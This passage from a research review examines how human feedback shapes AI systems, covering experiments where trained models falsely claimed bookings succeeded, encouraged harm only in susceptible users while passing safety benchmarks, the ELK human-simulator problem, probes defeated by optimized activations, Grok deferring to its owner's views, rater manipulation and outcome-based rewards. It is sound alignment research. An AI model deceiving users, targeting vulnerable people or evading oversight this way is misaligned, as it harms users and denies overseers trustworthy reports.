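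In one setting, simulated users wanted to book a ticket and could not see that the booking tool had failed. They tended to give bad ratings when the system mentioned the error. After training, the system often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk users out of the trip. The users wanted a ticket and an accurate report, but they gave good ratings because they believed a false report. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and gave good ratings for encouragement. Here the system learned to please users rather than mislead them about a fact.

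Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of the users in the therapy setting reward harmful encouragement. The system learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else sound advice. Simple arithmetic explains why. Suppose a good rating is worth 1 and a bad one −1, and that the other 98 per cent of users reward sound advice:

| Behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | −0.96 |
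| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.96 |
| Encourages only the susceptible 2 per cent | 1.00 |

A system that can recognize susceptible users gains 0.04 by treating them differently. In the experiment, these users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the behaviour also emerged with less explicit cues. A developer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no susceptible users.

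Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

- They mixed standard safety data into the training, up to three quarters of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the system's scores on safety benchmarks, so the system looked safer than it was.
- They used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings. In the booking setting it stopped the false claims of success, but the system learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter often missed.

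Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity usually missed the problem too. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained system scored the same on these tests as the original. The system's written reasoning also gave no clear warning, because it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Harmful behaviour also increased in larger models (Gemma 2, up to 27 billion parameters).

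Because the users were simulated, these results are limited evidence about real users. For example, in a setting about risky decisions, Williams and colleagues programmed users to have a good experience after making the harmful choice, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. The experiments show that a model can learn to give bad advice even when only a small minority of users reward it, but they don't measure how many real users would.

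### Eliciting latent knowledge

In the booking example, the system's input included the error message that the user could not see, so a developer might train the system to answer questions such as "Did the booking succeed?" But if the people rating these answers can't see the error message either, training still rewards answers that convince them, even when those answers are false. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, described the general problem, usually called ELK, of how to train a system to report what it knows when evaluators can't check the answer.

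Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people choose the actions whose predicted video looks good. Some sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly in those cases, the system must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal computation. The developers add a component called a reporter, which uses this computation to answer questions, and train it on situations people understand well.

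Training could produce two very different reporters. A direct translator converts the system's own picture of events into an answer. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. If $o_S$ is the information available to the system and $o_E$ the information available to the evaluator, the two answers are

$$a_{\text{direct}} = \arg\max_y P_S(y \mid o_S), \qquad a_{\text{simulator}} = \arg\max_y P_E(y \mid o_E),$$

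where $P_S$ and $P_E$ are the probabilities that the system and the evaluator give to each possible answer $y$. Suppose the question is "Is the diamond still in the vault?" and the system's picture of events is accurate.

| What happens | Evaluator's conclusion | Direct translator | Human simulator | Answers rated correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both |
| A thief takes the diamond in view of the camera | No | No | No | Both |
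| A thief takes it after taping a crude photograph over the lens | No | No | No | Both |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a perfect fake image | Yes | No | Yes | Only the simulator's |

The two reporters receive identical ratings in the first three cases, so training on those ratings doesn't favor either one. Their ratings differ only in the fourth case, where the evaluator is wrong and rewards the human simulator.

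Suppose careful doctors rate a system's answers about well-understood drugs and never make a mistake. The system may learn to report its own best estimate, or it may learn to predict what the doctors would conclude. The difference appears only when someone asks about a drug that the doctors misjudge.

### Why more ratings do not help

The two reporters still earn the same number of approvals if developers collect ten times as many ratings of cases like the first three, but the human simulator earns more if they include cases like the fourth. If 1 per cent of the ratings are mistaken, it earns 100 more approvals than the direct translator over 10,000 ratings, and 10,000 more over a million.

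Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a system honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable, and robustly capable if it earns the highest possible reward under every change of conditions considered. Their first theorem about feedback is that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every robustly capable system simulates the evaluator. The second is that even if the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training, a training method that does not favor any robustly capable system over another may still produce a simulator instead of an honest system.

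The second theorem establishes only a possibility, and real training favours some solutions over others. Neural networks tend to learn simpler rules first, and reporting what the system already represents could be simpler than modelling a person, so training might favour honest reporting. Burns and colleagues (2023) found some evidence for this. They trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, and the strong models avoided some of the weak models' errors, but not all. However, a model trained on human text may already be good at predicting what people would conclude, so nobody knows which reporter is simpler in general. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems that are not agents, such as the one that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025.

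Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to collect better labels instead of more of them. In one approach, a person secretly operates the vault, tries to fool the other evaluators, and then records what really happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would make mistakes on these cases, but one that simulates an observer who checks for every trick known to people would not. That second reporter would still miss a trick that relies on physics nobody understands. In another approach, AI assistants teach the evaluators more about the world so that they can label more cases, but teaching people everything the system has learned might take far more computation than training the system did.

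They also imagined people adopting whichever model of the world predicts the video best. That model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, in which case people could not use it to answer the question. These objections concern the worst case, and Christiano and colleagues deliberately reject a method if they can describe any plausible situation in which it fails. A method that fails their test might still work on the systems developers build.

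### Proposed answers in 2025 and 2026

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress within a year, either toward a solution or toward a clear understanding of the difficulty. Friedl and colleagues helped clarify the difficulty but offer no solution. Their impossibility result covers methods that depend only on a system's behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that examine its internal activations.

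Early experiments with this approach were encouraging. Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes of the models' activations could usually still recover the correct answer. But when Wen and colleagues tried a probe on their own RLHF-trained models, it did little better than guessing, although a similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. Perhaps the probe failed because Wen's models often had no internal record that their answers were wrong.

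Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a forensic test in which investigators show a suspect the true detail of a crime among decoys and look for a stronger response to it. The method has three steps:

1. Take multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly, and record its activations at the end of each option.
2. Average the difference between the activations for the correct option and those for the wrong ones. This gives a direction in the space of activations.
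3. On a new question, choose the option whose activations lie furthest along that direction.

Dingeto tested a method on eight models instructed to give wrong answers. The method identified the correct option 70 to 87 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 40 per cent on questions the models could not answer even without those instructions. After developers used training to remove knowledge from a model, the method's accuracy fell to about the level for unknown questions. The method can therefore help distinguish a model that withholds an answer from one that doesn't know it.

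This does not yet solve ELK, because Dingeto fitted and tested the direction on questions with known answers. The true option is also the one a well-informed person would choose, so the direction could represent either the truth or that person's choice. For the vault example, the direction needs to be tested on questions that people get wrong. Developers also cannot safely train a system to satisfy the probe, since a model trained to hide its recognition can defeat the probe. Dingeto cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues (2026) in which optimized activations reduced a probe's detection rate to zero while the harmful behaviour continued.

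In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) proposed telling the system how reliable each evaluator is. During training, every prompt includes a description of the evaluator, and the reward reflects that evaluator's weaknesses. When the system is in use, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in the training data. They hope the system will have learned how evaluators' flaws affect their ratings and can extrapolate to an evaluator with none.

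They tried this on one-digit addition, where a 7-billion-parameter model had to judge whether a user's sum was right. Rejecting a wrong sum earned a reward of 1, and accepting it earned $s$, the evaluator's suggestibility, which varied from 0.5 to 1.5. They then tested the model with a description of an evaluator whose suggestibility was zero. It accepted 21.6 per cent of wrong sums on average, compared with 47.9 per cent for a model trained without descriptions. But the results varied widely between training runs, and in three of the nine runs the method failed to overcome the model's tendency to agree.

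The test was also easier than the vault problem. Whenever $s$ was below 1, the true verdict received a higher reward than the false one, so the training data contained many examples that paired a description of a fairly strict evaluator with a reward for the truth. In the vault problem, the fake image is perfect, so even the strictest available evaluator would reward the wrong answer. The system would have to infer what a better evaluator would conclude from something that no human evaluator had ever noticed.

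## Whose goals enter: raters, interested parties and developers

Most evaluators who reward agreement or believe an invented trial aren't trying to change the system. The shareholder in the drug example might be, since he profits if the system recommends the drug. Developers have more influence than either, because they choose the evaluators, write their instructions and decide how to use the ratings. Better sampling can make ordinary ratings more representative, but it doesn't stop an evaluator from lying. No method of collecting ratings constrains the company that runs the training.

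### Who rates, and under what conditions

People who rate answers are rarely a random sample of anyone. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, apply the catalogue of errors that survey statisticians use to the practice of training AI on observed preferences. Three kinds matter most for ratings:

- The people asked may differ from the population that the developers care about.
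- Those who decline to answer may differ from those who respond.
- Respondents tend to agree with whatever they are asked, or to pick the first or last option.

Collecting more ratings reduces random sampling error, but not the bias that arises when some users are more likely to rate than others. Suppose half of a product's users prefer the reassuring answer about the drug, and 20 per cent of them rate it with a thumbs up or down, compared with 10 per cent of the other users. Two thirds of the ratings will then favour reassurance, whether the company collects a thousand or a million.

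Paid raters are a selected group too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research showing that annotators' beliefs and identities affect which language they label as toxic, and that language datasets disproportionately match the views of Western, white, college-educated and younger people. Pooling ratings into one score also hides disagreement. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 31,250 ratings and comparisons of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each example. Reward models matched these judgements less well where people's tastes diverged, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. These findings mostly concern toxicity and taste, so they are only indirect evidence about questions of fact.

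Working conditions might also affect raters' choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that comfort and validate immediately. They have no data on this. Their paper contains a hypothesis, five predictions, a plan for an audit and a pilot study that they have not yet run. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers see violent and abusive material for low pay, at high volume and with little support. It is unknown whether the people who compare chatbot answers work under similar conditions, or whether such conditions change their choices.

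Even a small effect of strain on raters' choices would be worth looking for, because optimization can amplify it. If strained raters make 20 per cent of the comparisons, and strain raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points, that answer's overall win rate rises by 3 points. A rise from 50 to 53 per cent puts its score 0.12 above the alternative's. With the penalty weight $\beta$ at 0.1, optimization multiplies its odds by $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3, so a policy that would have given the comforting answer half the time now gives it 77 per cent of the time.

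As with a wish that evaluators share, more ratings would not remove the shift, and hiring more people from the same vendors would add less precision than the headcount suggests. If $N$ raters work in groups of $n$, and judgements within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the ratings are about as informative as those of

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent raters. For 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, that is 48. The usual quality checks would also miss the shift. Agreement between raters stays high when they share a condition, and a reward model tested on held-out ratings from the same people will appear accurate.

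Pay could in principle reward accuracy, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but only where the company already knows the answers.

Rodemann and colleagues would rather have developers state principles in advance than infer them from behaviour. For example, most people accept that someone who prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$ should prefer $x$ to $z$, but in experiments they often violate this rule. A developer who adopts the rule could ask for the first two comparisons and deduce the third. Such rules make preferences consistent but don't make them depend on the truth, since an evaluator who always ranks good news above bad news is also consistent.

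Rodemann and colleagues' main example also supports their case less than they suggest. They compared two methods of choosing words from GPT-2 XL, an early language model. An automatic measure of similarity to human writing favoured one method, but human readers preferred the other in 66 per cent of judgements of coherence and 59 per cent of judgements of fluency. This is evidence against imitating human text, but it relies on observed human preferences. They also acknowledge that training on preferences has improved performance, as it did for InstructGPT.

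### Political slant in reward models trained on facts

Developers could try to avoid raters' preferences by fitting the reward model to true and false statements. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, did this and found a political slant. They used three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, and four datasets:

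- TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit false answers;
- FEVER, which contains claims drawn from Wikipedia;
- SciQ, a set of science questions;
- 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote.

Each reward model then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each pair containing a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. The left-leaning statements received higher average scores in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the gap usually grew with model size. Three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also tended to score left-leaning statements higher.

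The slant varied by topic. The table shows the approximate advantage of right-leaning statements, calculated by adding Fulay's published regression coefficients. Negative numbers mean left-leaning statements had the advantage. The two columns use different scales.

| Topic | Fitted to facts | Fitted to human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 | −0.67 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 | −0.54 |
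| Renewable energy | −0.11 | −0.86 |
| Climate change | −0.07 | −1.37 |
| Taxation | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 | −0.48 |

Fulay and colleagues found political content in only about 2 per cent of TruthfulQA and less than 1 per cent of the other datasets, and the slant remained when they removed it before training. They also tested whether style could explain the slant. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used more negations, for instance, a reward model might learn to penalize "not". They trained a simple model that uses only short runs of words. It showed a similar slant on the machine-written facts but no clear relation to the slant on the other three datasets, so style explains little of the result.

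The reward models fitted to facts showed their largest left-leaning gap on unions, and they favoured the right on the death penalty. This pattern poorly fits a simple claim that the facts favour left-leaning positions. The facts may do so on some topics, plausibly including climate change, where one side of the political dispute has often denied well-established findings, but the models' gap there was fairly small.

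The test statements are another possible source. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote both sides of each pair, and *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that a version of this model leaned strongly left. The model may therefore have argued the left-leaning side better, although Fulay and colleagues told it to keep the style and length of each pair similar and audited the results.

The most promising explanation for political slant in reward models is that they inherit associations from pretraining. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. When asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while a Llama-based model that the same developer had trained on the same preferences favoured "Freedom". The researchers also trained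 their own reward models on both families with identical data and settings, and the difference persisted. They measured a preference for words about achievement over words about relationships, not for left over right, so their results show that inheritance happens but not that it causes political slant.

Pythia's developers pretrained it on the Pile, a public collection of text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that 4.46 per cent of the documents in the Pile lean left and 1.75 per cent lean right. If careful factual writing and left-leaning positions tend to occur together in that text, a reward model that learns to favour careful factual writing could also come to favour left-leaning positions. This is a conjecture, and the indirect evidence is mixed. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning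 changed models' scores on a political questionnaire whether or not the added data was political, which supports the conjecture. But *Only a Little to the Left* found that base models were close to neutral and moved left only after instruction tuning, so an imbalance in the pretraining text doesn't produce a slant by itself. A direct test would repeat Fulay's training on base models that differ only in the political balance of their pretraining text.

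Later studies also disagree about whether larger models lean further left. *Large Means Left* (2025) found that they did on statements from a German voting guide, whereas *Only a Little to the Left* found that size had little effect among open instruction-tuned models.

Some of the slant measured in chatbots may also come from the tests themselves. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that questionnaires that force a model to agree or disagree can create an apparent lean. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaned left on three questionnaires but moved right when the prompt described the asker as a conservative Republican. The models that started furthest left moved most. Part of the left lean usually found may therefore come from models agreeing with the kind of person who tends to run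 such tests. This cannot explain Fulay's result, because the reward models in that study scored statements without any asker.

The slant in Fulay's models is not human-goal bias by the definition used here, because the training labels recorded facts instead of raters' wishes. But it does limit what developers can expect from better labels, because a reward model trained only on statements labelled true or false can still favour one side of a dispute that the labels did not cover.

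### Raters who misreport to steer the result

The shareholder can influence the system more by rating insincerely. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who know how developers will combine the ratings. A method is strategyproof if no rater can ever get a result they like better by misreporting what they want.

As in Lang and Forré's model, a rater's benefit from an answer is the sum of the answer's features, each multiplied by the weight the rater gives it. Developers infer each rater's weights from their comparisons, then train the system to give the answers with the highest average benefit.

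The numbers below are invented, but the trick comes from one of their proofs. Two answers about the drug differ in three features, and none of the ten raters cares about the third.

| Answer | Accuracy | Favours the manufacturer | Ends with a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Promotional | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

Nine raters give accuracy a weight of 1 and everything else 0. The tenth rater, the shareholder, cares only about the manufacturer, also with a weight of 1. If everyone reports their weights honestly, the accurate answer has an average benefit of 0.9 and the promotional one 0.01. Suppose the shareholder pretends to want only summaries, with a weight of 10. The promotional answer now appears to have an average benefit of 1.0, so the system learns to give it. The shareholder gains 0.1, each of the others loses 1, and the true average falls from 0.9 to 0.01.

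Exaggerating his real interest would have failed, because the answers differ by only 0.1 on that feature and a weight of 10 would have raised the promotional answer's average to just 0.1. He succeeds because the answers differ much more on a feature that nobody else defends. He can convey the exaggerated weight through his choices, without stating any numbers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a sincere weight of 1 means choosing the answer with a summary 73 per cent of the time when the answers are otherwise equal. A weight of 10 means choosing it practically every time, so to a developer he looks like an unusually consistent rater.

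Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that two published methods for combining diverse preferences can be manipulated, and that a single rater can make the result of one of them almost arbitrarily bad. Both methods estimate each rater's preferences separately. An ordinary reward model pools all comparisons, which limits one person's influence. If the shareholder always chose the promotional answer over the accurate one, and the other nine raters chose the accurate answer 73 per cent of the time, the accurate answer would still win 66 per cent of comparisons. Nearly a third of raters would have to vote as he does to reverse the result. Pooling still isn't strategyproof. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it resembles the Borda count, a voting rule that can reward insincere rankings.

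No method can fully prevent raters from misreporting their preferences strategically without a serious drawback. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that a voting rule with at least three possible winners gives somebody a reason to vote insincerely unless one voter dictates the outcome. Kleine Buening and colleagues extended this result to RLHF. They showed that with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method, meaning one that gives raters no reason to misreport, in the worst case achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit. For example, a method that always obeyed one rater out of ten might choose an answer that benefits only that rater, even if all ten liked another answer almost as much as their favourites.

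They get around this limit by assuming that the system can adjust each feature of its answers independently. Their method then has three steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across raters instead of the average.
3. Train the system to do as well as possible under the least favourable weights within the margins.

In the example, the median weights are 1 for accuracy and 0 for the other two features. The shareholder's 10 has no more effect than a 1 would. With perfect knowledge of the reported weights, nobody can gain by lying. With $n$ comparisons per rater and $d$ features, the possible gain is at most about

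$$\kappa\sqrt{d/n},$$

where $\kappa$ is larger when a rater's comparisons cover the possible behaviours poorly. The method's shortfall from the best average benefit is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{d/k} + \kappa^* k\sqrt{d/n},$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best behaviour. The first term shrinks with more raters, but the second grows. If a developer doubles the number of raters, each must make about four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant, so the total number of comparisons rises eightfold.

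The median also ignores minorities. If four patients in ten badly need a warning about an allergy and the other six don't care, the median weight on the warning is zero, although the average is not. The guarantee about the shortfall holds only when the median and average weights are close, which they are not when preferences are this lopsided. The assumption that features are independent is also questionable. An answer that promises recovery to a patient with a three-in-ten chance of it cannot also be accurate, so the system cannot adjust reassurance and accuracy separately. The results are theoretical and do not measure how often real raters try to steer a system.

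Even a perfect version would only make raters report their preferences sincerely. If most of them want to hear that the drug works, the median will reflect that wish.

### Developers' choices

Developers can also give a model a political lean on purpose. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) includes one model tuned toward the right and one tuned toward the left. When asked for policy recommendations, both mostly gave advice that matched the intended side. The ordinary chatbots in the comparison gave mainly left-leaning advice, and base models leaned left more mildly. These results show that deliberate tuning works, but they are not evidence that any company intended its chatbot's lean.

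Some companies publish the standards they train their models toward. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, sets an objective point of view as the default on contested topics. In October 2025 OpenAI reported testing its models with about 500 prompts on 100 topics for faults such as expressing personal political opinions or covering one side more fully. GPT-5 was about 30 per cent less biased than earlier models by that measure. This suggests that a company can move its models' answers toward a written standard. However, OpenAI defined the bias, wrote the test and used its own model to grade the answers, and the models also differed in many other ways.

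The clearest documented cases concern Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In May 2025, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that on 14 May someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorized change to the system prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts and monitor its answers around the clock.

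Two months later xAI described a case in which nobody had given such an instruction. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it reasoned that an AI has none, but that it was a product of xAI. It then searched for what the company or Musk had said on the topic so it could match their views. xAI changed the prompt again and published the new wording. The company's statements are good evidence of what went wrong, because xAI was admitting a fault. But outsiders cannot verify who made the change in May or why Grok 4 had learned to defer to its owner.

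A system prompt is comparatively easy to inspect and correct. xAI could reverse the May change as soon as the company found it, and anyone can now read the published versions. Rating guidelines affect the model during training. If a company told raters to prefer answers that suited its owner, their choices would shape the model's parameters. Removing that influence would require more training, and publishing the system prompt would not reveal it.

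### Removing viewpoint from ratings

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, combines ratings differently. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. The algorithm selects notes that are rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other. If X displayed the notes with the highest average ratings instead, the larger political camp would decide which notes appear. Wojcik and colleagues described the algorithm in *Birdwatch*, a 2022 paper named after an early version of the system.

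At its core, the algorithm predicts the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the general level of ratings, and $i_u$ is how generous the rater is. The viewpoint term, $f_u f_n$, is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness after the algorithm has allowed for viewpoint. X's published rule requires $i_n$ to reach about 0.40 before a note can appear, although the company has added more models and checks over time.

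The algorithm fits all the terms to the ratings at once, without labels for who is on the left or right. It penalizes large values five times more heavily in the general terms than in the viewpoint terms, so it attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where it can.

Suppose that 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1, that all are equally generous, and that $\mu$ is 0.2. Ignoring the small effect of the penalty, two notes fare as follows:

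| | Partisan note | Broadly useful note |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in the larger camp | 90% | 70% |
| Approval in the smaller camp | 10% | 70% |
| Average approval | 74% | 70% |
| Viewpoint, $f_n$ | 0.4 | 0 |
| Helpfulness, $i_n$ | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The partisan note has the higher average rating, but only the other note passes the threshold. Adding more raters from the larger camp would raise the partisan note's average without changing its helpfulness score.

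In a survey experiment, Wojcik and colleagues found that notes chosen this way did better than notes chosen by simpler vote counts. They also found that people on Twitter who saw these notes were less likely to share the annotated posts. In a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Allen and colleagues checked a sample of 205 displayed notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97.5 per cent of them entirely accurate. They did not compare these notes with rejected ones, so some of the accuracy may be due to the volunteers who wrote the notes rather than to the way the notes were chosen.

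Developers could score chatbot answers in the same way. In 2025, Li and colleagues proposed also using Community Notes volunteers' ratings to train the language models that draft notes. The method needs several people to rate each answer, each person to rate many answers, and a record of who gave which rating. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that public preference datasets don't reliably identify the rater.

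A more basic objection is that agreement across camps is not the same as truth. When one camp rejects a fact, an accurate note about it gets the same low score as the partisan note in the example. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election for which volunteers had written accurate notes, and found that X was not showing the note to all users on 209 of them. On such questions, the algorithm protects readers from one-sided notes partly by showing no note at all, whereas a chatbot still has to answer.

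The algorithm also does not remove the influence of wishes that both camps share. Suppose a note exaggerates the benefit of a drug, and 90 per cent of each camp approves it because both camps include patients and their relatives. The note then has a viewpoint of 0 and a helpfulness of 0.7, and it scores higher than an accurate note that disappoints everyone.

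## Training on outcomes instead of opinions

A note that exaggerates a drug's benefit may please everyone who rates it, but their approval doesn't change how many patients recover. Several research groups have therefore tried to train systems on what happens after an answer, or on automatic checks, instead of on evaluators' opinions of it. Others use neither outcomes nor ratings, and reward answers for being consistent with one another.

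### Hindsight feedback

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, still used ratings but collected them after the outcome. They argue that advice is useful mainly because of what people do with it. An evaluator who rates advice at the end of a conversation has to predict its consequences, and the advice influences that prediction. A system can therefore earn higher ratings by making people too optimistic.

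As in Lang and colleagues' software example, the rating depends on how good the evaluator believes the result to be. Hindsight feedback replaces the evaluator's beliefs with probabilities from a world model, a program that simulates what happens once the user has acted. The answer still affects the result through the user's actions, but raising the evaluator's hopes no longer raises the rating. Liang and colleagues point out that this holds even if the world model is inaccurate, as long as it doesn't take the conversation as an input.

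Their main test used a shopping assistant. The assistant sees the features of three products. The customer has to ask about these features and needs one in particular, such as 8K resolution in a television. A customer who buys nothing gets a utility of 0, and one who buys an unsuitable product gets −1. For a suitable product, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,250 when $1,000 would have been enough gets 0.8.

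Suppose that none of the three televisions has 8K resolution. If the assistant says so, the customer buys nothing and gets a utility of 0. If it claims that one of them does, the customer leaves happy, expecting a utility near 1, but gets −1. The false claim is therefore rated higher than the honest answer at first, but lower after delivery. In one such case, a model trained on immediate feedback claimed that two televisions met the requirement when neither did, while a model trained with hindsight said that none of them did.

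A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 served as the customer, the evaluator and the world model. The table shows results for an assistant based on Llama 2. Satisfaction and utility are both on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Feedback during training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
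| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own, much smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The last row supports the claim about inaccurate world models. The small model simulated outcomes less well, but most of the improvement remained.

Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with two assistants based on Llama 3. Right after the conversation, participants rated the assistant trained on immediate feedback 3.74 out of 5 and the one trained with hindsight 3.69. After learning whether their purchase met the requirement, they rated them 2.65 and 3.71. Buyers chose to return the product 64 per cent of the time with the first assistant and 23 per cent with the second. Developers who had only the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant.

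The training also had a modest effect outside the shop. On a public test for invented facts, average accuracy rose from 44 to 50 per cent with hindsight feedback and fell to 43 per cent with immediate feedback.

In the shop example, a table already records the outcome, so the simulation only has to show it. In the patient's case, the world model would have to simulate whether the drug works. If it had learned from overly optimistic brochures that seven in ten patients recover, its simulated patients would recover too often, and evaluators would reward the answer "Yes, you can expect it to help." Hindsight removes the incentive to mislead evaluators, but it doesn't correct the world model's errors, including any that come from people's wishful thinking.

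Evaluators also have to look far enough ahead, since a drug may relieve symptoms within a week and damage the liver within a year. Liang and colleagues prove that if evaluators see $N$ steps of the future, the estimated difference in utility between two policies is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma},$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. With a reward range of 1 and $\gamma$ at 0.9, the bound is 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty.

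Even a real outcome can mislead an evaluator who sees only one. Suppose a treatment helps about three in ten patients. If the patient the evaluator sees recovers, a false promise that the treatment would work looks better than an accurate statement of the odds.

### Rewards settled by events

Proper scoring rules avoid this problem because the accurate probability earns the best average score over many cases. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues used one as a training reward in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025). They took 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and later added 100,000 program-generated questions. A model with 14 billion parameters received each question with news headlines from before a chosen date, and stated a probability. Its reward was the negative of Brier's penalty, the squared difference between forecast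 and outcome. The researchers used each question only once because a model that sees the same questions again starts to memorize the results.

They tested the model on 1,265 later questions. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between the probabilities a system assigns to events and how often those events happen.

| Forecaster | Brier penalty | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
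| The trained model, combining seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket's price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training on outcomes made a small model slightly more accurate than a much larger one, but people betting their own money were still clearly more accurate than both.

The experiment also showed that an implementation detail can spoil a proper score. A common training algorithm, GRPO, samples several forecasts for each question and divides the differences in their rewards by the spread of those rewards. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.9 and the model samples two forecasts, 0.9 and 1.0. If the event happens, the penalties are 0.01 and 0, and if it doesn't, they are 0.81 and 1. The forecast of 0.9 has the lower average penalty, 0.09 against 0.10. But after the division, the gap between the two rewards is the same size whether or not the event happens,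 so training favours the forecast of 1.0, which scores better nine times in ten. In the experiment, 39 per cent of the forecasts from a model trained this way were below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division the share was 8 per cent, although some answers then drifted into Chinese or gibberish.

In a follow-up study, *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used a program to write 5,120 training questions from news articles. A separate language model looked up later news to decide what had happened. They trained Qwen3-32B on these questions and tested it on 293 others that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. Training lowered its Brier penalty from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. The starting model was hardly better than a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent, which would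 give a penalty of 0.25. But the trained model also beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, which scored 0.211. Most of the researchers behind both studies work at Lightning Rod Labs, which offers a platform for generating such training data, so independent replication would be valuable.

Other researchers use outcomes to train more than the final forecast. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for forecasts based on evidence it had to find on its own. The model scored 0.254 on 265 questions, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, a difference too small to mean much. *AlphaBet* (2026) uses the outcome of an event to train an agent's decisions at several dates before it.

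Developers could train a system in the same way on medical records, by having it predict whether each patient will be well after six months. However, a patient considering a drug wants to know whether they would do better with it than without it, and nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient. Randomized trials measure the average difference, so a system could learn to predict their results, but there are far fewer trials than patients.

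### Rewards for stated confidence

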